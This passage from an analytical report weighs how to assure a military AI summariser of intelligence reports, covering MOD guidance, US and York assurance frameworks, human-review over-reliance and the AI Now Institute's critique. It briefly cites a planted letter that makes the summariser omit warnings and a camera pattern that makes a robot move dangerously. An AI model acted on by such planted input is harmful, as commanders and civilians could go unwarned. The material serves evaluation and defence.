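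Paragraph 42 recommends that teams identify what other sources are available to someone who receives AI advice, because these show how much influence the AI has. If an intelligence officer briefs the commander separately from the same reports, that briefing may reveal a minefield missing from the AI summary before anyone moves. If the officer has started preparing the briefing from the AI summary, the commander has only one source, although there appear to be two.

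### Human review and over-reliance

MOD's approval scheme assumes that controls work as intended, and the summariser's main control is a person. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed most of the planted errors even though the text was in their own field, which suggests that this control may not work as intended. Their results don't show how many of the misses were due to over-reliance on the AI, because careful readers also miss errors in text that a colleague wrote.

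Research on older kinds of automation helps explain why review fails. Richard and colleagues summarise studies in which more automation improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but left operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation failed. As a system becomes more reliable, people watch it less closely. For operators supervising remote vehicles and similar equipment, the time available to intervene was consistently among the best predictors of success and often mattered more than experience. Explanations did not reliably help and sometimes increased over-reliance, especially when they only made the output seem more plausible. Much of this work involved machines that a person could watch, so its numbers may not apply to written summaries, but the reasons for inattention probably do.

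The watchkeeper's job gets harder as the tool becomes more reliable. If the tool omits something on 4% of nights, four watchkeepers sharing the duty would each encounter about four omissions a year. After three months of good pages, an officer has little reason to suspect the next one. Approval rates don't reveal this problem, because they rise both when the tool improves and when approval becomes a habit. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation, and why.

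Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, thinks the focus on human oversight distracts from the more basic problem that generative AI is inaccurate. She says its accuracy is often around 50%. No single figure can describe every task, and the paired trial would measure the summariser's own accuracy. But she is right that a reviewer cannot make up for a poor model, because it produces more errors than a watchkeeper has time to find. With a good model, the difficulty is that errors are too rare to keep the watchkeeper alert.

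The headquarters can measure over-reliance. It could plant 100 warnings in past reports and have one group of officers list the threats from the reports alone. A second group would have the same reports but would use them to review AI pages that left out the planted warnings. If the first group found 90 and the second noticed only 40, the AI pages would have caused officers to miss about 50 warnings. A third group could list the threats before seeing the AI pages, to test whether this order protects them. The headquarters should repeat the trial after six months, because volunteers on their first day with a tool haven't yet learned to trust it.

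Listing the threats first would probably work best, but it requires the officer to read every report. The tool would save only the time spent writing.

### The 2025 defence framework and the BIG argument

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, by staff from the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, applies a system-level approach to American programmes. Its top claim is that a system will do its job without creating unacceptable risks for as long as it is in service and used as approved. A programme's team breaks this into smaller claims and decides in advance what evidence each one needs and who will review it. The team tests, improves and retests the system until the reviewers accept the case. After fielding, it reassesses the system at regular intervals and after major changes.

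The framework is meant to catch risks that no single specialist review covers. In its example, security testers check a robot for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both approve the robot, and neither notices that a misleading pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. A planted letter poses the same kind of problem for the summariser because it is a security attack that causes a performance failure.

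But the framework sets no acceptable level of performance or risk and prescribes no test methods. It says practical use will need more detail. It also defines a system as "assured" when the relevant people have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. Two headquarters could therefore both follow every step even if one asked for 300 trial nights and the other for 30.

The nearest civil equivalent is the University of York's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) balances safety against other ethical concerns, integrates social and technical evidence in one argument, and grounds that argument in established practice, such as judging risk in context. It is intended for both narrow systems and general-purpose models. The American framework also covers whether the system achieves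 its mission, so a summariser that produced harmless but useless pages would fail its top claim but might pass a pure safety case. The ethical side of the BIG argument gives more weight to people outside the headquarters, such as civilians living near a bridge that the summary calls clear.

Both differ from the safety cases that AI developers have begun to write for their models. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to these, offers sixteen arguments that a developer could combine. It grades each on practicality, strength and how well it would apply to very powerful systems, and none gets the top grade on all three. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that this line of work mostly justifies releasing a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't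 crash in tests. Habli helped write both York papers, so their agreement is not independent support.

This criticism also applies to part of the summariser's assurance case. The headquarters made none of the decisions that shaped the model, so its evidence about the model comes from testing a finished product. It did decide to restrict access, keep the instructions fixed and refuse oversized batches. The case is therefore close to traditional safety engineering for everything around the model, but much weaker for the model itself.

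### The objection from the AI Now Institute

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have kept the terms of safety engineering but changed their meaning, which the paper calls "safety revisionism". In the older practice, which the paper traces to the nuclear industry, elected representatives and regulators help decide how much risk society will accept. Engineers then make a safety case, which is an argument showing that a system meets that threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West say that developers' frameworks blur these steps and make claims too vague to check, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". An officer who hears the term "safety case" may wrongly assume that the system has met the usual military standard.

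They also reject general benchmarks as evidence for military use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. The AI Now Institute warns that "untested, unreliable" systems are becoming normal in defence.

To show what a real threshold looks like, Khlaaf and Myers West give the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective functions, such as an emergency shutdown. The last column here applies the rule of three to the highest failure rate that each level allows:

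| Level | Failures when needed | Risk reduction | Clean, independent trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 30,000 |

Running 30,000 trials at one page a night would take 82 years. By this standard, a few hundred good summaries are evidence for only the lower levels.

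Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a measure of acceptable risk, which directly conflicts with paragraph 208. Their reason is that AI fails in different and less predictable ways, so it can be more dangerous than people even when its average error rate is the same. Suppose 40 headquarters receive the same minefield warning, and the officer at each has a 4% chance of leaving it out. If the officers' errors are independent, the chance that ten or more headquarters miss the warning is about three in a million. If all 40 instead use one model that has a 4% chance of omitting the warning everywhere and otherwise includes it everywhere, that chance is 4%. The average number of misses is the same in both cases, but the shared model could leave the whole force unwarned.

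### The reply

Much of the objection is about developers' own frameworks, which differ from the defence documents. MOD ties approval to each use of a model and tells teams to keep using traditional assurance methods (paragraph 205). Khlaaf and Myers West themselves insist that safety depends on context and that assessments must address specific uses or stated risk thresholds. An assurance case for one summariser at one headquarters does address a specific use.

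The tradition they defend also allows for system-level safeguards, and they describe the integrity levels as setting how much risk a team must remove through system-level or operational measures. But each measure needs its own evidence, and human review does badly by this standard. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.5, because two-thirds of the errors remain. Even level 1 requires a factor of ten, so the reviewer would have to catch at least 90%. The summariser may not need to meet an integrity level, but the comparison shows how little protection human review of its output may provide.

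The objection is strongest on thresholds, because neither JSP 936 nor the American framework gives a number for acceptable risk. A team that can tailor the rules, tolerate some wrong outputs and compare its system with tired officers could lower the standard in small steps without anyone deciding to. To prevent this, the risk owner should write down the maximum rate of serious omissions before seeing any results, and keep that limit even if the officers do worse. The comparison with officers would then be an additional test, and the trial would report severe, simultaneous and enemy-induced failures separately from the average.

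The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* lists among its open questions whether any AI system can reach the levels that safety-critical uses demand. That is a separate question, and a good argument about a summariser wouldn't answer it for a weapon.

### Uses where the argument holds

The system-level argument holds when something other than the model can catch or contain an error before it does harm, and the team has measured how well it does so. By that test, the same model can be suitable for one job and unsuitable for another:

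| Use | Protection outside the model | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a passage in a manual | The user opens the passage and reads it | Whether a more relevant passage exists |
| Drafting supply requests | Rules on quantity and recipient, then approval by a logistics officer | Whether the request suits the unit's needs |
| Summarising the night's reports | Fixed inputs, a word search, a reviewer and the original reports | Unusually worded warnings that every check misses |
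| Maintaining a naval picture | Source labels and independent observations | Where to look next, and so which errors come to light |
| Recommending targets within minutes | Rules that block listed protected sites | Nearly everything else |

The argument is good for the manual search and the limits on supply requests. For the summariser, it works well against invented facts, because a reviewer can trace each statement to a report. It works less well against omissions, where the risk owner would rely on the measured performance of the model and the watchkeeper together. That could be enough for a routine briefing if the trial results met the agreed limit.

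Assuring the whole system instead of the model doesn't work for rapid advice on targets. A rule can block a strike on a hospital on the protected list, and a tester can prove that it does, but the rule can't block a strike on an unlisted building where families took shelter an hour ago. If the model's advice leaves out a report that the families are there, an officer with two minutes to decide has no time to search the original reports, so the families' safety depends on the model.
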